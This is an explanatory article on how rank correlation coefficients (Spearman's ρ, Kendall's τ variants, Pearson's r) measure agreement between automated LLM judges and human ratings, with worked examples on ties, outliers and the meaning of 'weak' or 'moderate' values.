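# Rank correlation between automated and human ratings of subjective quality, and how to read weak values

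## What is compared when an automated score is checked against human ratings

Rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same items. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it to check automated judges, which are programs, now usually large language models, that score the quality of stories, summaries, speech clips or conversations. Human raters are slow and expensive, so a research team collects human ratings for only a sample of items, has the judge score the same sample, and correlates the two sets of scores. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, describes this as the common way to evaluate such judges and adds that people often read the result as a measure of how well the judge evaluates. Whether that reading is justified depends on what was compared.

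### The parts of a validation study

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) has a typical study design, and many later researchers have reused its data. Sixteen summarisation systems each summarised the same 100 news articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: coherence (whether the sentences build on one another), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (whether each sentence is well formed) and relevance (whether the summary picks out what matters).

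Raters differ, so researchers usually average their scores for each item. This average is the item's panel mean. One SummEval item summarises a story about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace. The three experts' coherence scores for it added up to 8, so its panel mean for coherence is 2.7. An automated judge reads the same article and summary, usually under similar instructions, and returns its own score, perhaps a 3. Over all the items, this gives a column of human scores and a column of automated ones, and the correlation coefficient describes how closely the two columns move together.

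The columns can hold averages instead of scores for single items. Fabbri and colleagues averaged each system's scores and correlated the averages, which tests whether a metric puts systems in the same order as the human ratings. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) tested an early language-model judge on the same dataset, but correlated scores for single summaries. Coefficients from the two designs are not comparable, even though the underlying ratings are the same.

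### Why there is no answer key

A coherence score can't be checked against a correct answer, as an answer on an arithmetic test can. When experts' scores for a summary differed by more than two points, Fabbri and colleagues had the experts review the summary again and let them see each other's scores. Agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on a coefficient where 1 means full agreement. The experts still disagreed more about coherence and relevance than about the other two qualities, and Fabbri and colleagues suggest this may be because coherence and relevance are subjective.

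Professionally trained raters also disagree. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a benchmark for German legal reasoning, cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by 6.47 points on average, and only 42% of grades were within one point of the answer's mean.

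Only some of this variation is error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three sources: raters interpret the task differently, their attention lapses, and the form makes them choose one option even when they find several reasonable. Better or more careful raters would have fewer lapses, but they could still reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one.

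A panel's mean rating hides how much the raters disagreed. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have a mean of 3, and so do ratings of 1, 3 and 5. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, objects to averaging because a single "gold" label erases legitimate alternative views. Averaging does cancel some of the raters' slips and gives a steadier target than any one person's ratings, but that target is still the pooled opinion of particular people. When an automated judge departs from it, the judge may be wrong, the panel may be noisy, or both may hold a defensible view. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs instead of Human Judges* that a model and its human raters can also agree because similar biases affect both.

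### Order, value and spread

Readers may take "the judge correlates 0.6 with humans" as an answer to any of three questions. The first is whether the judge puts items in the same order as people do. The second is whether it gives the same values, so that a 4 from the judge means what a 4 from the panel means. The third is whether it spreads its scores as people do, so that a large difference in human opinion appears as a large difference in the judge's scores.

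The following table is a constructed example. Five people have rated five summaries, and three imaginary judges have scored them too.

| Summary | Panel mean | Low judge | Flat judge | Shuffled judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.90 | 3.8 |
| B | 3.8 | 1.8 | 3.95 | 4.4 |
| C | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| D | 4.2 | 2.2 | 4.05 | 3.6 |
| E | 4.4 | 2.4 | 4.10 | 4.2 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 4.0 |
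| Standard deviation | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Scores within one point of the panel | – | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pearson correlation with the panel | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The low judge's scores have the same order and spread as the panel's, but each is two points too low. An editor who discarded every summary scored below 3 would lose all five using the judge's scores and keep all five using the panel's.

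The flat judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the panel, and each of its scores is within 0.3 of the panel's. But its scores for the best and worst summaries are only 0.2 apart, compared with 0.8 for the panel, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that the summaries hardly differ.

The shuffled judge gives the same five scores as the panel but assigns most of them to the wrong summaries. Its average and spread therefore match the panel's exactly, and each score is within 0.6 of the panel's. But it ranks summary B first, while the panel ranks it fourth, so it is useless for choosing between the summaries.

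The within-one-point row uses a check from *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), which compares a judge's score with the mean score of 16 experts on a 1–5 scale. The check is easy to pass when human scores bunch together, as they do in the table and did in that study, where they bunched near the top of the scale.

Real automated judges can also match few of the human scores while preserving some of their order. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two open models with the experts' median fluency scores in SummEval. Gemma 3 matched the median on only 13% of the summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, mostly because both models gave lower scores. Their unrounded scores still kept some of the experts' order, with Kendall rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30. The experts' median was 5 for 86% of the summaries,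 so a program that always gave a 5 would have matched them far more often but could not have ranked the summaries.

The spread of scores can also differ even when the rankings agree. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) concerns source code that software reconstructed from a finished program, before and after a language model tidied it. The automated judge ranked the code much as one human rater did (a rank correlation of 0.77), but it reported an improvement 2.8 times as large. Nearly all of the difference came from the untidied code. For clarity of names, the human gave the untidied code an average of 2.05 and the judge gave it 1.10, while their averages for the tidied code were 4.60 and 4.65. The correlation alone would not have shown this discrepancy, and with a single human rater nobody can tell which of the two is off.

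### Standard deviation and Pearson correlation

The standard deviation measures spread: roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average. For the panel in the table, the average is 4.0 and the five distances from it are −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Squaring them gives 0.16, 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.16. The average of the squares is 0.08, and its square root is 0.28. (Many programs divide by one less than the number of items, which would give 0.32 here. With hundreds of items the difference is negligible.)

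Pearson correlation, written *r*, is what people usually mean by "correlation" without further description. It takes each item's distance from the average in both columns, multiplies the two distances, averages the products, and divides by the two standard deviations:

*r* = average of (*x* − mean of *x*)(*y* − mean of *y*) ÷ (standard deviation of *x* × standard deviation of *y*)

If items above average in one column are also above average in the other, the products are mostly positive and *r* is positive. For the panel and the low judge, the average product is 0.08 and the two standard deviations also multiply to 0.08, so *r* is 1. For the panel and the shuffled judge, the products are 0.08, −0.08, 0, −0.08 and 0.08, which sum to 0, so *r* is 0.

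The low judge and the flat judge both get a perfect 1.00 because subtracting each column's average removes any difference in level, and dividing by the standard deviations removes any difference in spread. The correlation measures only how closely the points would lie to a straight line if one plotted the judge's scores against the panel's.

*r* is undefined when a judge gives every item the same score, because calculating it would mean dividing by a standard deviation of zero. This happened in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), where GPT-4 gave a 5 for consistency to all 100 summaries from one SummEval system. Fabbri and colleagues' experts had given that system an average of 4.96, so GPT-4's scores were very close to the experts' average even though no correlation could be calculated.

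Another weakness of *r* is that extreme items can dominate it, because their large distances from the mean produce large products. Suppose we add a sixth summary, F, to the constructed table, and it is so bad that the panel and the shuffled judge both give it 1.0. The judge's Pearson correlation with the panel rises from 0.00 to 0.95, even though the judge still cannot order the other five summaries.

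In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found cases nearly as extreme in machine translation. The automatic metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores across 22 English–German translation systems. When they removed two outlying systems, the correlation fell to −0.01.

### How rank correlation became the usual check

Using ranks instead of scores limits this kind of damage. Summary F is ranked last however bad it is, and the shuffled judge's correlation is 0.43 when computed on ranks, compared with a Pearson correlation of 0.95. Ranks also require fewer assumptions about the rating scale. Nobody knows whether the step from 2 to 3 in coherence equals the step from 4 to 5, but a rank-based method assumes only that 5 is better than 4.

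The psychologist Charles Spearman published the idea of rank correlation in 1904. According to the PMC Lab, a personality-psychology group, his paper built on Francis Galton's work on correlation in the 1880s and introduced the concept of reliability, or how far noisy measurements can be trusted. Spearman's coefficient, ρ, is Pearson's *r* computed on ranks. In 1938 the statistician Maurice Kendall proposed an alternative, τ, based on counting the pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order.

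Both were used with older automatic metrics before they were applied to language-model judges. Machine translation research did most to establish the practice. Mathur and colleagues report that the Conference on Machine Translation, which has run a yearly contest for translation metrics since 2007, first used Spearman's coefficient as its official measure. The contest moved to Pearson's in 2014 because many translation systems had almost equal scores, and Spearman's coefficient fell sharply when a metric ordered these systems differently from the human raters.

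Summarisation researchers kept using rank coefficients. Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 with their prompting method reached a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with SummEval's human scores, averaged over the four qualities. ROUGE-1, a much older metric that counts words shared with a reference summary, reached 0.192. Part of the coefficient's appeal is that it works on both a word-overlap fraction and a 1–5 rating without any conversion. Bavaresco and colleagues later applied Spearman's coefficient to all the graded ratings in a collection of 20 datasets and 11 models. Researchers who want to compare their judge with earlier ones have an obvious reason to report the same coefficient.

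### The values researchers now report

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models to judge medical text. Across the 13 studies compared on score correlation with human experts, values ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. A GPT-4 judge reached 0.92 on a test of clinical interviewing skills, while GPT-4o reached 0.48 when rating counselling responses on five subjective aspects of safety.

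Ten of those 13 coefficients are Pearson's and three are Spearman's. Li and colleagues rightly warn that correlation and agreement measure different things, and they say that correlation shows whether a judge preserves the experts' relative ordering. That description fits Spearman's coefficient but only loosely fits Pearson's, as summary F shows, so the median of 0.69 is a poor benchmark for a ρ from another study. Li and colleagues decline to pool the results into one estimate because the tasks, rubrics and validation designs differ too much.

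Outside medicine, Spearman values are often lower. Bavaresco and colleagues found an average of 0.50 for GPT-4o on graded ratings, with values ranging from 0.17 on one set of Chinese–English translations to 0.82 on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports 0.26 and 0.30 for two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their average scores were also too high, by 23.0 and 9.5 points, an error that the correlations do not measure.

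*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares one language-model judge with the mean of three human raters on three kinds of work. The correlation was 0.58 for image generation, 0.17 for outreach and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. The judge was the same each time, so a low coefficient depends on the items and the human raters as well as the judge.

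## How Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients work and what their values mean

Calculating a correlation by hand makes values such as 0.16 or 0.58 easier to interpret. In the made-up example below, a panel and an automated judge each scored six stories, and neither gave two stories the same score. Rank 1 is the lowest score and rank 6 the highest.

| Story | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
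| Panel's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Judge's rank | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Difference | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Difference squared | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The judge has swapped A with B, C with D and E with F. It gets the best and worst stories wrong, though no story is more than one place from its correct position.

### Spearman's ρ: how far items are out of place

When there are no ties, a shortcut gives the same ρ as computing Pearson's correlation on the ranks, where *n* is the number of items:

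*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1)

The squared differences in the table sum to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36 ÷ 210 = 0.83.

The constants in the formula only set the scale. For six items, ρ = 1 − (sum / 35). A judge whose order matches the panel's exactly has a sum of 0 and a ρ of 1, while the reverse order gives a sum of 70 and a ρ of −1. Random orders have an average sum of 35, or a ρ of 0.

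### Kendall's τ: how many pairs are in the right order

Six stories form 15 pairs. In 12 of them the judge and the panel put the same story higher, and the exceptions are A–B, C–D and E–F. Kendall's coefficient is the difference between the two counts as a share of all pairs:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs = (12 − 3) ÷ 15 = 0.60

The judge's pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs it orders as the panel does, is 12 ÷ 15, or 80%. Without ties every pair is either right or wrong, so accuracy always equals (τ + 1) ÷ 2. A τ of 0 therefore means that half the pairs are in the right order, as they would be on average if the judge tossed a coin. (Tied scores break this simple link, and statisticians have devised several variants of τ to deal with them.)

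### Why the two coefficients differ

*Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) describes a general formula that covers Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients. For each pair of items, the formula multiplies the gap between them in one set of ratings by the gap in the other. It then adds up the products and divides by a constant that makes perfect agreement equal 1. Pearson's coefficient uses gaps between scores, Spearman's uses gaps between ranks, and Kendall's uses only the sign of each gap, +1 or −1.

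Spearman's ρ can be calculated by multiplying, for each pair of stories, the gap between their human ranks by the gap between their ranks from the judge. For the six stories, these products would add up to 105 if the judge's order were perfect. The 12 correctly ordered pairs contribute 90, and the three wrong pairs contribute only −3 because each involves neighbouring stories. ρ is therefore 87 ÷ 105, or 0.83. Kendall's τ weights every pair equally, however close the two stories are in rank, so the same three errors lower it much further.

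Neither coefficient determines the other. This table, also constructed, adds two more judges of the same six stories.

| Judge's ranks for A to F | Sum of squared differences | ρ | Pairs in the panel's order | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 12 of 15 | 0.60 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 12 | 0.66 | 12 of 15 | 0.60 |
| 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 0.83 | 13 of 15 | 0.73 |

The second judge makes one large mistake, placing the worst story fourth. It orders as many pairs correctly as the first judge, so its τ is the same, but its ρ is lower because squaring the rank differences gives large ones more weight. The third judge has the same ρ as the first but orders one more pair correctly.

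The coefficients differ in size in the same way for real automated judges. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to build judges for long research reports written by AI systems. Each question had 16 reports, and the organisers computed each coefficient separately for each question, then averaged the results. The winning judge's overall scores had a ρ of 0.71, a τ of 0.56 and a pairwise accuracy of 78%. For the lowest-placed team's judge, the figures were 0.33, 0.24 and 62%.

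The winner's τ of 0.56 does not make it a weaker judge than one with a ρ of 0.60 in another study. The two coefficients can also rank the same two judges differently. DeepSeek-V3.2, a baseline run by the organisers, had a slightly higher ρ than team IITBHU's entry (0.610 against 0.608) but a slightly lower τ (0.474 against 0.479). Both margins are too small to be good evidence of which judge was better.

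Averaging the coefficients makes comparison between papers even harder. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025), which presents a judge for software engineering tasks, reports the mean of Kendall's, Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients to make methods easier to compare. That may work for methods tested on the same data within the paper, but the mean can't be compared directly with a single coefficient from another paper because it measures neither a distance in ranks nor a share of pairs.

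### Changes that leave both coefficients the same

If the judge of the six stories added two points to every score, no story would change rank, so ρ would still be 0.83 and τ would still be 0.60. The same would be true if the judge compressed scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 4.01, 4.02, 4.03, 4.04 and 4.05. But rounding the compressed scores to one decimal place would turn the first four into 4.0, and most of the ranking would be lost.

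The same two changes, in the low judge and the flat judge of the previous section, did not affect Pearson's coefficient. The rank coefficients are also unaffected by uneven changes, such as squaring positive scores or stretching only the top of the scale, because, as Xu and colleagues note, they stay the same under any transformation that preserves order.

Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients compare only the order of the ratings. This is useful when a judge's scale is arbitrary, but neither coefficient can show whether the judge's scores are too low, too high or too close together.

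### A relation that rises and then falls

Both coefficients measure whether human ratings tend to keep rising as the judge's scores rise. They can miss a strong relation of another shape. For example, they could miss the relation if a judge gave longer stories higher scores but the panel preferred stories of medium length.

| Story, from shortest to longest | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
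|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Panel's rank | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 84, so ρ is exactly 0. The judge orders 14 of the 28 pairs correctly, so τ is also 0. Yet the panel's ranks rise steadily up to the fourth story and then fall steadily.

A judge's scores can carry a good deal of information about what the panel likes even when ρ is 0 and the judge is useless for ranking. A plot of one set of scores against the other would reveal the pattern. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) therefore goes too far in explaining a ρ of 0 as meaning that the two rankings are essentially random relative to each other.

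### From a correlation to a share of pairs

Readers often want to know how many pairs a judge with a given correlation orders correctly. There is an exact answer if the judge's scores and the panel's jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to two variables. If their Pearson correlation is *r*, then over a large number of items:

*ρ* = (6/π) × arcsin(*r*/2)

*τ* = (2/π) × arcsin(*r*)

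pairwise accuracy = (*τ* + 1) ÷ 2

The arcsine comes from the differences between items' scores. For two items drawn at random, the difference in the panel's scores and the difference in the judge's scores are also normally distributed with correlation *r*. The judge is right about a pair when the two differences have the same sign. Sheppard's theorem gives the probability of this as ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. For *r* = 0.5 the arcsine is 30 degrees, or π/6, so the judge is right in ½ + 1/6, or two-thirds, of pairs.

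| Pearson's *r* | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the panel's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |

A judge with a correlation of 0.3 does better than guessing but still orders about two pairs in five wrongly. Even at 0.9 it gets one in seven wrong, and it would need a correlation of about 0.95 to order 90% of pairs correctly. Many of these pairs are nearly equal in quality, and a good judge is most likely to get those wrong.

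The table also shows why a τ of 0.49 and a ρ of 0.68 can describe equally good judges. Spearman's and Pearson's values, by contrast, are almost equal for normal data. *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (de Winter, Gosling and Potter, 2016) gives the largest possible difference as 0.018.

Quality ratings are seldom normally distributed, so the conversion is only approximate. It works well for the contest that Chen and colleagues describe. For ρ values of 0.71 and 0.33, the formulas predict accuracies of 76% and 61%, close to the actual 78% and 62%. The scores for single qualities fit less well because they contain ties. For how well a report followed its instructions, the winner's τ of 0.42 gives a predicted accuracy of 71%, but the organisers measured 64%.

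Without any assumption about the distribution, ρ constrains accuracy much less. Xu and colleagues give limits that hold for all untied data. For a large set of items with a ρ of 0.30, the limits guarantee only that τ is between −0.13 and 0.53, so the judge orders between 43% and 77% of pairs correctly. When the scores are available, counting the correctly ordered pairs is better than converting from ρ.

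### When Pearson and Spearman disagree

When ratings are not normally distributed, Pearson's and Spearman's values can differ widely, and the gap can show where on the scale the agreement lies. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide to having language models rate words for properties such as familiarity, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) recommend computing both. They explain that the correlation depends largely on items at the high or low end if Pearson's value is higher, whereas a higher Spearman's value means that the agreement lies mainly in the middle and items at the extremes deviate. They expect large gaps mostly for lopsided ratings, such as how strongly words relate to smell, where most words score low and a few score high.

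The very bad summary F in the previous section, which inflated Pearson's value far more than Spearman's, is an example of the first kind. De Winter and colleagues simulated a milder version with 200 data points, a Pearson correlation of 0.231 and a Spearman correlation of 0.222. They then added a single point, trying every position up to five standard deviations from the centre. Pearson's value ranged from 0.100 to 0.312, while Spearman's ranged only from 0.204 to 0.233.

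A Spearman value higher than Pearson's is harder to interpret, because the judge may not have misplaced any items. In another constructed example, a panel gives six stories 1.0, 1.8, 2.6, 3.4, 4.2 and 5.0, and a judge gives them 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 5.0. The order is perfect and ρ is 1.00, but Pearson's *r* is 0.72 because the points follow a sharp bend instead of a straight line. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, make a similar comparison with two hypothetical translation metrics. Pearson's coefficient is higher for the metric that is noisy but roughly linear, Kendall's is higher for the one that is perfectly ordered but curved, and Spearman's is high for both.

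Converting scores to ranks can also exaggerate small differences. Two stories with panel means of 4.01 and 4.02 may be one rank apart, the same as two neighbours with means of 2 and 3. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) raises this concern about word ratings, where a difference between 1.01 and 1.02 has no psychological meaning. It addresses the problem by computing both coefficients twice, once on the original values and once on values rounded to whole numbers. If ρ drops sharply after rounding, much of the agreement was in differences too small for a person to notice.

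In *Myths About Linear and Monotonic Associations*, van den Heuvel and Zhan (2022) show that Pearson's coefficient is the better choice for testing whether two variables are related at all for some curved relations, and that rank coefficients are better for some linear ones. This contradicts the usual advice to use Pearson's coefficient for linear relations and a rank coefficient for other relations that only rise or only fall.

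Practical comparisons of Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients are just as mixed. De Winter and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 200 people from a survey of 9,077 drivers, most of whom answered "never" when asked about particular mistakes and violations. On average, the sample's Spearman coefficient was closer to the whole group's Pearson correlation than the sample's Pearson coefficient was (an average error of 0.061 against 0.070). For normal data with a strong correlation, however, Spearman's values varied more from sample to sample than Pearson's. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 ways of correlating 32 automatic metrics with human ratings on six datasets. Pearson's coefficient, calculated over all items at once, was the best at telling metrics apart and ranked them most consistently. Because calculating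 both coefficients takes only one more line of code, there is little reason to report Spearman's alone.

### Where "weak" and "moderate" come from

Papers often describe the strength of a correlation in words, though no standard defines the terms. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), for example, describes Spearman correlations of 0.50 to 0.62 between models and human raters as moderate to strong.

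The best-known labels come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called a correlation of 0.10 small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, recount that Cohen offered them reluctantly, for planning sample sizes when researchers had no better basis, and later told friends he regretted it. They call the labels meaningless unless researchers specify what a correlation is being compared with and for what purpose. They base their own labels on typical findings in psychology. One review they cite found an average correlation of 0.19 across 708 combined results from earlier research, so they call 0.20 medium and 0.30 large.

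Akoglu (2018), in *User's guide to correlation coefficients*, lists three more labelling schemes, from a psychology textbook by Dancey and Reidy, the politics department at Quinnipiac University, and a medical statistics article by Chan. The table shows them alongside Cohen's labels and Funder and Ozer's, with the share of correctly ordered pairs for normally distributed data.

| *r* | Cohen | Funder and Ozer | Dancey and Reidy | Quinnipiac | Chan | Pairs in order |
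|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | small | medium | weak | weak | poor | 56% |
| 0.3 | medium | large | weak | moderate | fair | 60% |
| 0.5 | large | very large | moderate | strong | fair | 67% |
| 0.7 | large | very large | strong | very strong | moderate | 75% |

A correlation of 0.3 can thus be called weak, fair, moderate, medium or large. Mate, Bushnell and colleagues (2022) observe in *What is with all these different correlation thresholds?* that such labels often cause confusion.

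The psychological benchmarks are especially unsuitable for automated judges. A correlation of 0.3 between a personality trait and someone's behaviour is impressive because many other things influence behaviour. A judge and a panel are supposed to rate the same quality of the same text, so one would expect them to agree far more closely. None of the schemes accounts for noise in the human ratings, and some apply the same cut-offs to ρ and *r*. Applying those cut-offs to τ as well would make a judge look worse just because its developers chose that coefficient.

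### Why squaring does not help

Some authors square the correlation instead, so that 0.30 becomes "only 9% of the variance". Funder and Ozer think this is even worse than using Cohen's labels. In their example, a player tosses a nickel, worth 5 cents, and a dime, worth 10, and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The nickel's result correlates 0.45 with the total winnings and the dime's 0.89. Squaring these correlations gives 20% and 80%, as if the dime mattered four times as much as the nickel, though it is worth only twice as much.

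A judge's ρ² is the share of the variance in the panel's ranks that can be predicted linearly from the judge's ranks, not the share of the judge's decisions that are correct. A judge with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance but orders about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with half for a judge with a correlation of 0.

Funder and Ozer suggest describing practical consequences instead, for example with a display that Rosenthal and Rubin introduced in 1982. The display presents a correlation of 0.30 as 65 successes among 100 treated patients and 35 among 100 untreated ones. This suits yes-or-no outcomes, but it would overstate how well a judge that gives graded scores agrees with the panel. If the scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.30, about 60 of every 100 stories in the judge's upper half are also in the panel's upper half.

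## What tied ratings do to rank correlation

The formulas for untied rankings rarely fit real ratings. On a five-point scale, any six items include at least one tie, and ties multiply as raters score more items. If a rater spread SummEval's 1,600 summaries evenly over the five scores, about 20% of all pairs would tie. Ratings are usually less even, which creates more ties. On fluency, the experts' median was 5 for 86% of the summaries, so at least 74% of the pairs tied.

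Averaging ratings reduces ties, because three raters using a five-point scale can produce 13 different means. Gao and colleagues still found many ties among panel means. In SummEval, 10% of pairs tied on coherence, but 53% tied on fluency and 67% on consistency, where most summaries scored near the top. In a set of chatbot replies that raters marked only as understandable or not, 84% of pairs tied.

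Automated judges produce ties too. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), open models scored each response in a pair from 1 to 5, and GPT-4 had already preferred one of the two. Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% were ties. For InternLM2.5 20B, the figures were 16.9% and 85.9%, so 69% were ties.

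### How tied items share a rank

When items tie, each gets the average of the places the group occupies, so two stories that tie for second and third place both get rank 2.5. Spearman's ρ is then the Pearson correlation between the two columns of ranks, as before.

In this constructed example, human raters use the whole five-point scale for ten items, while the judge gives nine of them a 4 and the last one a 5.

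| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human rank | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Judge's score | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge's rank | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The average rank is 5.5 in both rows. Item J is 4 above the average in the human ranking and 4.5 above it in the judge's, which gives a product of 18. The products for the other nine items add up to 2, so the total is 20. The squared distances from the average sum to 79 for the humans and 22.5 for the judge:

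*ρ* = 20 ÷ √(79 × 22.5) = 0.47

The judge never rates a worse item above a better one, yet its ρ is only 0.47, less than half the theoretical maximum of 1. No other way of assigning nine 4s and one 5 would give a higher ρ. Moving the 5 to another item leaves both sums of squares unchanged, so ρ depends only on how highly the humans ranked the item that gets it. ρ is 0.47 if the 5 goes to I or J, 0.18 if it goes to an item the humans rated 4, −0.12 for one they rated 3, −0.36 for one they rated 2, and −0.53 for item A.

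Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data*, warn that a small coefficient can mislead when ties narrow the range of possible values. They study counts with many zeros, such as insurance claims, and use a version of ρ whose scale is not adjusted for ties. In one of their simulations, the average estimate was 0.35 and the highest possible value was 0.40. Knowing the maximum also helps in interpreting a judge's coefficient, but dividing by it would be a mistake, because the judge in the example would then score a perfect 1.00 despite leaving 36 of the 45 pairs undecided.

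The shortcut formula for ρ in the previous section fails when there are ties. Here the squared differences sum to 61.5, and the formula gives 0.63 instead of 0.47. If the judge gave all ten items a 4, the formula would still give 0.52, even though those scores contain no information. Gao and colleagues define ρ using only this formula, even though their data contain many ties. Anyone writing their own code should calculate Pearson's correlation on the average ranks.

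### What τ-a, τ-b, τ-c and gamma do with tied pairs

Computing Kendall's coefficient requires deciding how to treat pairs that either set of ratings ties. In the ten-item example, the judge and the humans put 8 pairs in the same order and none in opposite orders. The judge alone ties 31 pairs, the humans alone tie 1 (I and J), and both tie the remaining 5.

Statisticians have proposed several coefficients for tied ratings. All of them start with the number of pairs in the same order in both sets of ratings minus the number in opposite orders, but they divide this difference by different quantities.

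| Coefficient | Formula | Ten-item example |
|---|---|---|
| τ-a | net count ÷ all pairs | 8 ÷ 45 = 0.18 |
| τ-b | net count ÷ √(pairs the humans separate × pairs the judge separates) | 8 ÷ √(39 × 9) = 0.43 |
| τ-c | 2 × net count ÷ (*n*² × (*m* − 1) ÷ *m*) | 16 ÷ 50 = 0.32 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | net count ÷ (pairs in the same order + pairs in opposite orders) | 8 ÷ 8 = 1.00 |

τ-a, Kendall's original version, keeps every tied pair in the denominator, so it cannot reach 1 if either side has ties. τ-b, which Kendall published in 1945, removes each side's ties from that side's count, and reaches 1 when the judge and the humans tie exactly the same pairs and agree on the rest. Alan Stuart's τ-c, from 1953, allows for two scales with different numbers of scores. In its formula, *n* is the number of items and *m* is the number of different scores on the side that uses fewer, here the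 judge's two. Gamma ignores tied pairs altogether.

The next table, also constructed, compares four judges of the same ten items. None of them reverses a pair.

| Judge's scores for A to J | ρ | τ-a | τ-b | τ-c | gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
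| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

Gamma is 1.00 in every row, so it should always be reported with the share of pairs it excludes. In the last row, it is calculated from only 8 of 45 pairs. The third judge uses only three different scores, but its correlation drops little because it spreads them reasonably evenly. Most of the drop in the last row comes from putting nearly everything in one category.

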